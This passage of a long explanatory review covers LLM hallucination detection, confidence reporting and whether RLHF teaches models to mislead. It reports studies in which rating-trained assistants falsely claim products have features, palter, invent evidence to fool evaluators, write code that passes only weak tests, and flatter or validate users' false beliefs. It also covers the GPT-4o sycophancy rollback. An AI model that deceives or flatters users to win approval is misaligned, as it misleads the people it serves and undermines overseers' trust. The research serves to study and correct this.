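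The labels were imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with planted errors, the labeling system caught 81 percent of the errors but also flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details. Still, the probes transferred surprisingly well to short trivia questions, wrong answers to math problems, and text written by other models.

Other studies found much worse transfer. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes and more elaborate detectors were close to random on datasets they had not trained on, probably because they had learned quirks of particular datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions but not to specialized fields. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable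 from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000, but on held-out questions from the same datasets used to train the probes.

Sycophantic falsehoods are particularly hard to detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind, but probes trained on other kinds failed to detect sycophantic lies. Such a probe might catch an invented capital city but miss a chatbot agreeing with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Probes transferred better in pretrained models, so post-training seems to make a model's internal representation of sycophantic falsehoods less like that of other falsehoods. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, which suggests that varied training examples can solve part of the problem,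 at least for the kinds of falsehood that developers think to include.

### What a model writes about its own confidence

Most users can't see a model's internal activity. They can ask how sure it is, but the answer is often unreliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small post-trained models report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated and internal confidence in 30 models on ten tasks and found only a weak relationship on individual questions. Post-trained models often stated higher confidence and had larger gaps between the two.

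A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers to the same questions, sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure, when the answer appeared as the model's own. A user who wants a more candid assessment may therefore do better to paste the answer into a new conversation as their own suggestion than to ask "Are you sure?"

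*Grounding Probes* (2026) tested in two ways whether four models could detect claims in a response that a supplied source text didn't support. Asking the models directly and using the probability of "Yes" as the score gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728. Linear probes on the same models' internal activity reached 0.879 to 0.894. The gap shows that the models' internal activity contained useful information that the direct question failed to bring out. It doesn't show that the models could easily have given better answers, because the probes were trained on labeled examples. The test also covered only agreement with a supplied text, which is easier to check than a fact the model has to remember.

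### Missing information or unreported doubt?

When a model confidently states a falsehood, it may have no internal sign of the error, or it may have one and not act on it. Developers can train a model to report doubt that its internal activity already reflects, but a model with no such sign needs outside help, such as retrieval or a human check.

The best evidence that models fail to report doubt comes from questions about obscure and invented names. In Brzezinka's study, models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or nonexistent people. The models' internal activity separated the famous names from the others almost perfectly, yet the models declined to answer only twice and hedged once. However, the models were small, and the instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged caution. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Gemma, which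 leaned toward "yes" when they asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

Errors about familiar subjects can be harder to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name appears with Chicago so often that a model may wrongly say he was born there. The same association helps the model when Chicago is the right answer. The researchers looked for such errors among more than 12,000 questions by blocking the flow of information from the name to the answer. If this changed a wrong answer's probabilities a lot, they counted the error as based on an association with the name. In a Llama model, existing detection methods scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that had little to do with the name. Training the model to decline to answer worked on 82 percent of the errors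 without an association but only 33 percent of those with one.

Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that some errors are hard to detect. When they drew ten new answers to questions that post-trained models had got wrong with near certainty, the models repeated the same made-up answer in 68 percent of cases. Asking several times and looking for disagreement would miss these errors. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 before post-training but only 0.51 after it, where 0.5 is chance.

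Neither diagnosis covers every hallucination. Unreported doubt fits many made-up claims about obscure people, while missing information fits many errors that follow a strong association, including the one about Einstein and relativity. The error about Karpathy may fall between the two, since his name activated the familiarity features less than Jordan's did. The case for missing information is weaker in one respect, because a better detector might find signs of an error that the current one missed.

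### Is an internal probability a belief?

Saying that a model "doubts" or "knows" something may overstate what it does. A model can give a high probability to "visible from space" after "The Great Wall of China is" simply because people often write it, so the probability of a phrase isn't necessarily a judgment that the claim is true. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information is not enough for belief. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree has no beliefs about it. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) adds that even an internal state that tracks the truth might not be a belief, or come in degrees of confidence. A model's statements about its own confidence don't settle whether it has any, because training teaches it to imitate how people write.

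Researchers can still test whether an internal state works like a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions. A belief-like state should be accurate, coherent (70 percent confidence in a claim should go with 30 percent in its denial), uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. The evidence for use is fairly good. Changing Ferrando's features changed whether the model answered, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that internal and stated confidence each helped predict whether four models would abstain, though the two were only weakly to moderately correlated. The evidence for uniformity is the weakest, because probes often fail on new subjects.

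Calibration can be measured without settling this debate, because it compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. A probe that catches an invented citation is also useful whether or not the model believed the citation was real. But a probability alone doesn't show that a model is lying. The same caution applies to the Bullshit Index, a measure by Liang and colleagues that compares a model's claims with its internal "beliefs".

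## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead?

RLHF trains a model to give answers that people prefer. People sometimes prefer a false answer because they can't check it, and the training then rewards the model for being wrong. Researchers have produced this effect in small experiments, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' ratings. But RLHF has also made models more accurate, and the outcome seems to depend largely on what the raters can see.

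### How a rating becomes a reward

Engineers call the model that learns to imitate raters a reward model. It gives every answer a score, r, and the scores have to predict the raters' choices according to a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73 percent of raters will choose A. When developers then train the chatbot to score highly, they usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so training maximizes the average of

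r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the answer's probabilities under the new and original models, and β (beta) sets the size of the penalty.

A slight preference among raters can lead a model to give the preferred answer almost every time. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a false but encouraging answer to an honest one, and the original model gives the two equally often. The odds among raters are 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, a value chosen for the example, the best-scoring model raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and gives the false answer 98 percent of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this point, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

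The example illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Ratings are a fair guide to the quality of ordinary answers because most of those that please people are good. But an algorithm that searches for the highest ratings will also find answers that please people for other reasons, such as a confident tone.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things that developers tend to confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and whether the reward model predicts a good rating. A model that exploits only the reward model may produce barely readable text, which developers will notice. An answer that also fools people is much harder to catch because it can fool the developers too.

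### The shopping experiment

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares customers' ratings with what they bought in a simulated marketplace. Each customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or none. As with the 5G phone, only the assistant can see the table of features, which lists eight per product and leaves some unspecified. Some customers can't see the prices either.

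Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers in the main runs. It read the assistant's advice, decided what to buy and rated the service. It also chose between two interactions at a time, and 10,000 of these choices were used to train the assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

To measure how well each customer did, the researchers defined a utility score:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
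- −1 if the customer buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the shop sells one set without 8K for $1,000 and two with it for $1,500 and $1,850. Buying the $1,500 set gives a utility of 1,500/1,500 = 1. Buying the $1,850 set gives 1,500/1,850, or about 0.81, because the customer got the right feature but paid too much. Buying the $1,000 set gives −1, and buying nothing gives 0.

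As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Llama-2-7B ended with an average rating equivalent to 4.9 out of 5 and an average utility of −0.71. An unsuitable purchase is the only outcome that scores below zero, so at least 71 percent of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one case, the assistant told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Similar experiments with restaurant recommendations and online courses showed the same pattern.

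The researchers then delayed the rating. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the rater learns whether the product met the requirement before judging the assistant. A false claim about 8K can still make the sale, but it no longer gets a good rating. Utility after this training was +0.18. The average rating was lower than before, equivalent to about 3.8, presumably because honest advice often disappoints.

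The simulation doesn't have to be very good. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, utility was still +0.12. Its predictions were less accurate, but the assistant's sales talk couldn't influence them, so exaggerating didn't help.

An assistant that told every customer to buy nothing would have a utility of 0. Compared with having no shop, the assistant trained on immediate ratings was therefore much worse, and the one trained with hindsight was only modestly better. How much better it could have been depends on how often the shop stocked a suitable product.

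Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Participants asked about features or prices, received answers that one of the models had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately and again after buyers learned whether the product was suitable.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
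| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would see almost no difference between the two assistants. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, people's first impressions did not correlate significantly with how well they did.

The human study makes the result more convincing, but it covers only ten scenarios, and nobody spent their own money. The training relied on a simulated rater, whose preferences may differ from people's. The assistants were also small, and Llama-2-7B dates from 2023. Most importantly, the experiment rewarded only ratings from a customer who could not check the claim, whereas commercial developers also reward models for correct answers to problems with known solutions. The experiment shows what training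 on ratings can do in an unfavorable setting, but it is a poor guide to how often a current chatbot misleads users.

### Frankfurt's bullshit and an index to measure it

Training might have made the shopping assistant worse at interpreting the product table, or it might have stopped the assistant from reporting what the table contained. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1986 essay *On Bullshit* defines bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. This differs from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to contradict it.

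Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea of bullshit to ChatGPT in 2024 and distinguished two kinds. Soft bullshit is speech produced with indifference to the truth, and in hard bullshit the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what they are up to. Others object that a language model has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, so any intent to bullshit must be the designers'. Liang and colleagues reply that researchers can study what a model is trained to prioritize and what its internal probabilities indicate, and treat these as its "effective" intent and belief.

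Their Bullshit Index measures how far a model's claims depend on those probabilities:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

For each statement, the researchers record the probability the model assigns to its truth and whether the model claims it is true. The average probability is μ₁ for statements the model claims are true and μ₀ for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all the probabilities, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. The result, r, is a correlation that ranges from −1 to 1.

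For example, a model might assign four statements internal probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims the first two are true and the last two false, then μ₁ = 0.85, μ₀ = 0.15, σ ≈ 0.354 and q = 0.5, so r ≈ 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it claims the first and last are true and the middle two false, both averages are 0.5, so r is 0 and the index is 1. If it claims the first two are false and the last two true, r ≈ −0.99 and the index is again about 0.01, because its claims still depend on its internal probabilities just as strongly. The formula gives no value for a model that says "true" every time, because there are no "false" claims to average.

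Training on immediate ratings raised the index by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). To see what had changed, the researchers made three versions of the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, with the feature the customer wanted present, unspecified or absent. The table shows what Llama-3-8B claimed about the feature before and after training.

| Feature in the assistant's table | Claimed it was present | Expressed uncertainty | Claimed it was absent |
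|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The assistant became slightly more accurate about features that were present because it said yes so often. The three versions were equally common, so a customer had a 33 percent chance of getting the feature without asking. A customer who heard "yes" had a 73 percent chance before training and only a 39 percent chance after it. Unsupported claims increased most where the feature was unspecified. These claims resemble ordinary hallucinations, except that the pressure to supply the missing fact came from ratings.

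The model's internal probabilities changed less than its claims. After training, it often claimed that a product had a feature even when it gave this a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. Their evidence supports this reading, but they estimated "belief" from the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers, and post-training can distort these.

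The training also made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, more common and more harmful. Before training, utility was 0.49 lower for answers with paltering than for those without it, holding other kinds of bullshit constant. After training, the difference was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for unverified claims.

The effects were much smaller outside the marketplace. Paltering rose by 57.8 percent in the marketplace but by only 7.9 percent on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant. Another language model judged which responses counted as paltering. It mostly agreed with the majority of human raters, but the raters agreed very little with each other, so paltering is hard to distinguish from an ordinary sales pitch.

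### Misled raters and missing pages

Before the shopping experiments, Wen and colleagues had tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

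After RLHF, people's approval of the models' work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the work was barely more correct. People also made more mistakes in judging it. The table gives their error rates and the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
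| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setup, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented statistics and quotations that sounded relevant, while the original model's inventions were often nonsensical. In programming, the trained model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs passed.

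The experiment was influential because it seemed to use an ordinary training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (the chunks in which models receive text) to 482. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained had little chance of learning to be right. The reward model wasn't given the passages at all, so it could score arguments only on how good they sounded.

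Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full text. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during RLHF. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the gain depended on access to the full text.

Wen and colleagues said they deliberately limited what the reward model and the answering model were given, because people who rate long answers often can't check them. This is a reasonable defense of giving the reward model little information, but it is a weaker defense of withholding the passage from the model that had to answer, since honesty would not have helped that model find the right answer.

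The critique only partly undermines the original findings. It corrected just one of the three setups, because of a limited computing budget, and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the task descriptions cut short. The critique also accepts the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But the original error rates are probably a poor estimate of what competent developers would get. The corrected run is direct evidence that RLHF can make a model more accurate when the reward model has the information to recognize a right answer.

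### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Raters in the shop rewarded good news, and raters of conversations may also reward agreement, which would make RLHF a cause of sycophancy. Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 that models might seek human approval in unwanted ways, and Ethan Perez and colleagues tested for this in 2022. Sharma, Tong and colleagues then looked for it in five assistants of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023).

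"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, they often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked. Accuracy fell by up to 27 percent when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer. When users responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Companies have long since replaced these models, so the figures matter now mainly as the start of this line of research.

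To investigate where the behavior came from, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

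The researchers also examined the preference model used to train Claude 2, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. As they selected more strongly for high-scoring answers, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The selected answers were more truthful when the preference model's input began with a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, so the original model had sometimes scored less truthful answers above more truthful ones.

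Newer work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and more specific than this early research implied. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded answers from three preference datasets for how much they agreed with the user. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries to study differences in values.

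Much of the preference for agreement appeared where users were right, when a chatbot should agree. The datasets differed most when users were wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. Arena voters also leaned further toward agreement when the stakes were high. The preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on the choice of raters and instructions, and a developer who trains on Arena votes may be rewarding agreement in the personal disputes where users most need another view.

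Bhattacharjee and colleagues take their results as evidence against the simple account in which people like flattery and models learn to supply it. Their reading seems to fit the data, but the effect on a trained model could still be large, because strong optimization can turn a modest preference into a habit, as in the 60–40 example. A model trained mostly on users who are right may also learn that agreement is generally rewarded, and keep agreeing when a user is wrong.

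### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

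OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explains that the company combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

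OpenAI's checks before release failed. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it required for a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. Approval was therefore part of both the training and the test of whether the training had worked, and a test based on approval can't reveal that approval has become a bad measure.

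This episode involved a leading commercial model and real users, which makes it stronger evidence than the shopping experiment in that respect, but it is weaker in that nobody isolated the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and called its explanation an early assessment. Outsiders can't rerun the training with the thumbs-up signal removed to test its effect. The signal also came from users rating their own conversations, whereas most of the experiments above used hired raters or models that imitate raters. Users may want more strongly to hear that they are right.

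OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The last change resembles training with hindsight, although a user can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

### Warmth and personal details in newer models

Training a chatbot to be kind can make it more likely to agree with users, even if the developer collects no ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and co-authors showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Correcting someone can seem cold, so rewarding a model for warmth can teach it to leave corrections out.

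The Meta team tested a related mechanism. Developers now often use a language model as the judge during training and give it a written rubric that describes a good answer. The researchers searched 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make such a judge favor sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, some with rubrics that emphasized these values and others with matching rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained with the emphasized values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, given that the researchers had picked the values to produce it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

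They found a larger effect in 14 models that they did not train further. They wrote 3,298 messages as if from invented users, each designed to invite agreement, and another language model judged whether each reply endorsed something that it should have challenged. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation full of personal details also raised inappropriate agreement, even when the details belonged to a different invented user. A long analytical text with no personal details lowered it slightly.

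The messages were designed to draw out mistaken agreement, so the results don't indicate how often it occurs in ordinary use. They do suggest that although training may have created the tendency to agree, personal information can strengthen it during use, when no rater is involved. OpenAI likewise reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A developer who tests a model only in new conversations without personal information may therefore underestimate how readily it will agree with users whose details it has stored.

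## Why can an answer please people without benefiting them?

Training on approval is one possible explanation for why people like some answers at first and later regret them, but there are two competing explanations. Anthropic gives the example of someone going through a rough patch who asks an AI whether their partner is being manipulative. Suppose the partner is only exhausted from work, but the AI simply says yes. The user feels understood and rates the answer highly.

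The model may have agreed because it never learned what is good for people, including that snap judgments about an absent partner tend to end badly. It may have learned this but agreed anyway because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have learned what usually helps couples but had no information about this couple beyond what one of them typed, and no report of what happened next. The first problem calls for better training material, the second for a different reward, and the third for asking the user questions and following up. Choosing among these explanations requires an account of what benefits a person and why ratings measure it poorly.

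### What makes a life go well

Philosophers use "welfare" or "well-being" to mean what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. This excludes money, which is good only for what it brings. Most philosophers sort theories of welfare into three groups, as Derek Parfit did in 1984, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader scheme. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what you want, even if you never learn that you got it. Objective list theorists hold that several things, typically including happiness, knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them.

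Theories of welfare differ most over a comforting falsehood that nobody discovers. Suppose a retired teacher asks a chatbot whether his former students remember him, and it invents a page of affectionate messages from them. He is delighted, and dies years later without learning the truth. A hedonist would say that the answer benefited him. A desire theorist would say that it depends on what he wanted. If he wanted his students to remember him, the invented messages did nothing to satisfy that desire, but if he only wanted cheering up, he got what he wanted. An objective list theorist would count his happiness as a gain and his false belief as a loss, and weigh one against the other.

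Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, is the usual argument against hedonism. The machine would give you any experience you liked, such as the experience of writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests they want more than pleasant experiences. Hedonists reply that some of this reluctance may come from distrust of the technology or attachment to the life people already have. People who imagine they are already in the machine are much more willing to stay.

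In practice, the theories agree about most harmful answers. A shopper misled into buying a phone without 5G ends up frustrated, without the feature they wanted and with a false belief. The teacher's case is unusual because nothing went wrong. If he had organized a reunion because of those messages and nobody had come, a hedonist would condemn the answer too. A chatbot can't tell in advance which comforting falsehoods will stay harmless, so hedonists also have a good reason to want it to be honest.

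### Why choices don't reveal welfare

Companies often infer what people want from what people do, an approach economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show how this can go wrong in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), using the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

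Their mathematical model describes a person scrolling through posts or videos as two selves. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. The other is thoughtful and looks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as the person's real ones. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person automatically moves on to the next. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. While interested, it gets an average value of v from each item, and every item costs it W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. If the person visits at all, the averages are:

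thoughtful self's utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the thoughtful self is interested. The second covers the items the person keeps viewing after that interest ends. To see how engagement and utility diverge, suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 10 |
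| Harder to stop (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 14 | 6 |
| Very hard to stop (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 19 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer (q ≈ 0.947, p = 0) | 19 | 19 |

A company that measures only session length can't distinguish the last two rows, although the user gained almost nothing from one visit and a great deal from the other. Engagement peaks at 20 items, when p is 10/11 and utility is zero. If p rises further, visits do more harm than good on average, so the thoughtful self stops coming and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

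The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, so the harm can occur without advertising or greed. Content that is hard to stop viewing isn't always bad. If the value of each item in the example also rose by 0.4p, utility would increase from 10 to 11 as p went from 0 to 0.5, then decline as p rose further.

The model fits chatbots less well than social media feeds, because a chatbot's user usually has to type something to get the next reply, and each reply depends on the ones before. Among chatbot users, it probably applies best to people who keep asking for the same reassurance. It also assumes that the thoughtful self is right about what is good for the person, which a hedonist might dispute if eating the chips gave enough pleasure. The shopping experiment shows a different problem, since customers there knew what they wanted and chose badly because the assistant misinformed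 them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a more general objection to learning what people value from their choices. Developers often assume that the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably people choose well. The Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF has the same form. This model treats mistakes as random noise around a sound judgment, but real mistakes often lean in one direction. If 60 percent of raters prefer a false but encouraging answer because they can't check it, collecting more ratings will give a more precise estimate of that preference without correcting the mistake behind it.

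We can't tell from people's choices alone which ones were mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that even favoring simple explanations of those choices doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as the theory that people are trying to get as little of what they want as possible. Learning what people value from their choices therefore requires assumptions about how they make mistakes.

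Preferences may also be incomplete, as when someone can't rank two careers because each offers something the other lacks. A single score imposes a ranking the person doesn't have. Preferences also change, sometimes because people learn more and sometimes because they adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, so a person's later approval is not always better informed than their earlier one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept some training on preferences. They think a score can work well for narrow tasks such as grocery shopping or math homework, because people usually know how to trade one consideration against another. They also point out that RLHF raters usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as truthfulness or helpfulness, rather than expressing their own preferences as users, so the method can teach worthwhile standards. But a rater can judge a reply to be a good example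 of relationship advice without judging whether it is good for the person receiving it.

### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this problem in real use. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, analyzed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in five assistants.

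The team looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is scrubland. It could distort their value judgment by pressing them to put economic needs above a forest they care about. It could distort their action by drafting a public comment that they submit, for lack of time, even though it doesn't reflect their position.

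A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Severe potential for distorted beliefs meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Software grouped similar conversations and wrote summaries, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

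According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if Claude's rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

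Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle according to the paper (about 9.5 percent according to Anthropic's summary), but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Claude most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought. The second most common way was false precision, in which Claude gave exact answers to questions that nobody could answer exactly. Outright fabrication was rare, so a test that counts invented facts would miss much of what the team found, including many confident claims about what a third person was thinking or feeling.

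To see whether users liked these conversations, the team examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was much lower when users seemed to have adopted someone else's value judgment or taken actions that weren't true to their values.

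Distorted beliefs were the exception. Anthropic's summary states that users who "adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them" still rated their conversations favorably. The paper also reports above-average ratings, but for a broader group: people whose conversations contained signs that they had adopted incorrect beliefs. In the December sample, some users had clearly acted on such beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most still held the beliefs rather than expressing regret. But the high ratings may also come from people who had not yet acted on their false beliefs.

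The low ratings for distorted actions are less informative than they seem, because the software often identified these cases from expressions of regret, such as "you made me do stupid things", and a user who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. It would usually have missed people who sent Claude's message and were happy with it, or who regretted it and never came back. The finding about beliefs doesn't have this problem. It is also more worrying for anyone who hopes that users' later ratings will correct earlier ones, because someone who doesn't know that a belief is false has no reason to give the answer a low rating.

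Only some users rate conversations, they rate the whole conversation rather than a single reply, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. People who bring emotional problems to Claude may also be more grateful for any response. But Sharma and colleagues report similar patterns across topics, so a difference in subject matter is a less likely explanation.

The study mainly measured potential rather than confirmed harm. The researchers saw single conversations, not what people did afterward, and couldn't know anyone's real values. Opus's grades fell within one step of human graders' more than 95 percent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-step scale. Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own models, and two of the four authors listed Anthropic as their affiliation. This probably didn't lead the team to hide the problem, since the findings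 are unflattering. The team has published its grading instructions, but outsiders can't check the grades against the private conversations. Other companies' rates may be quite different.

### Testing the three explanations

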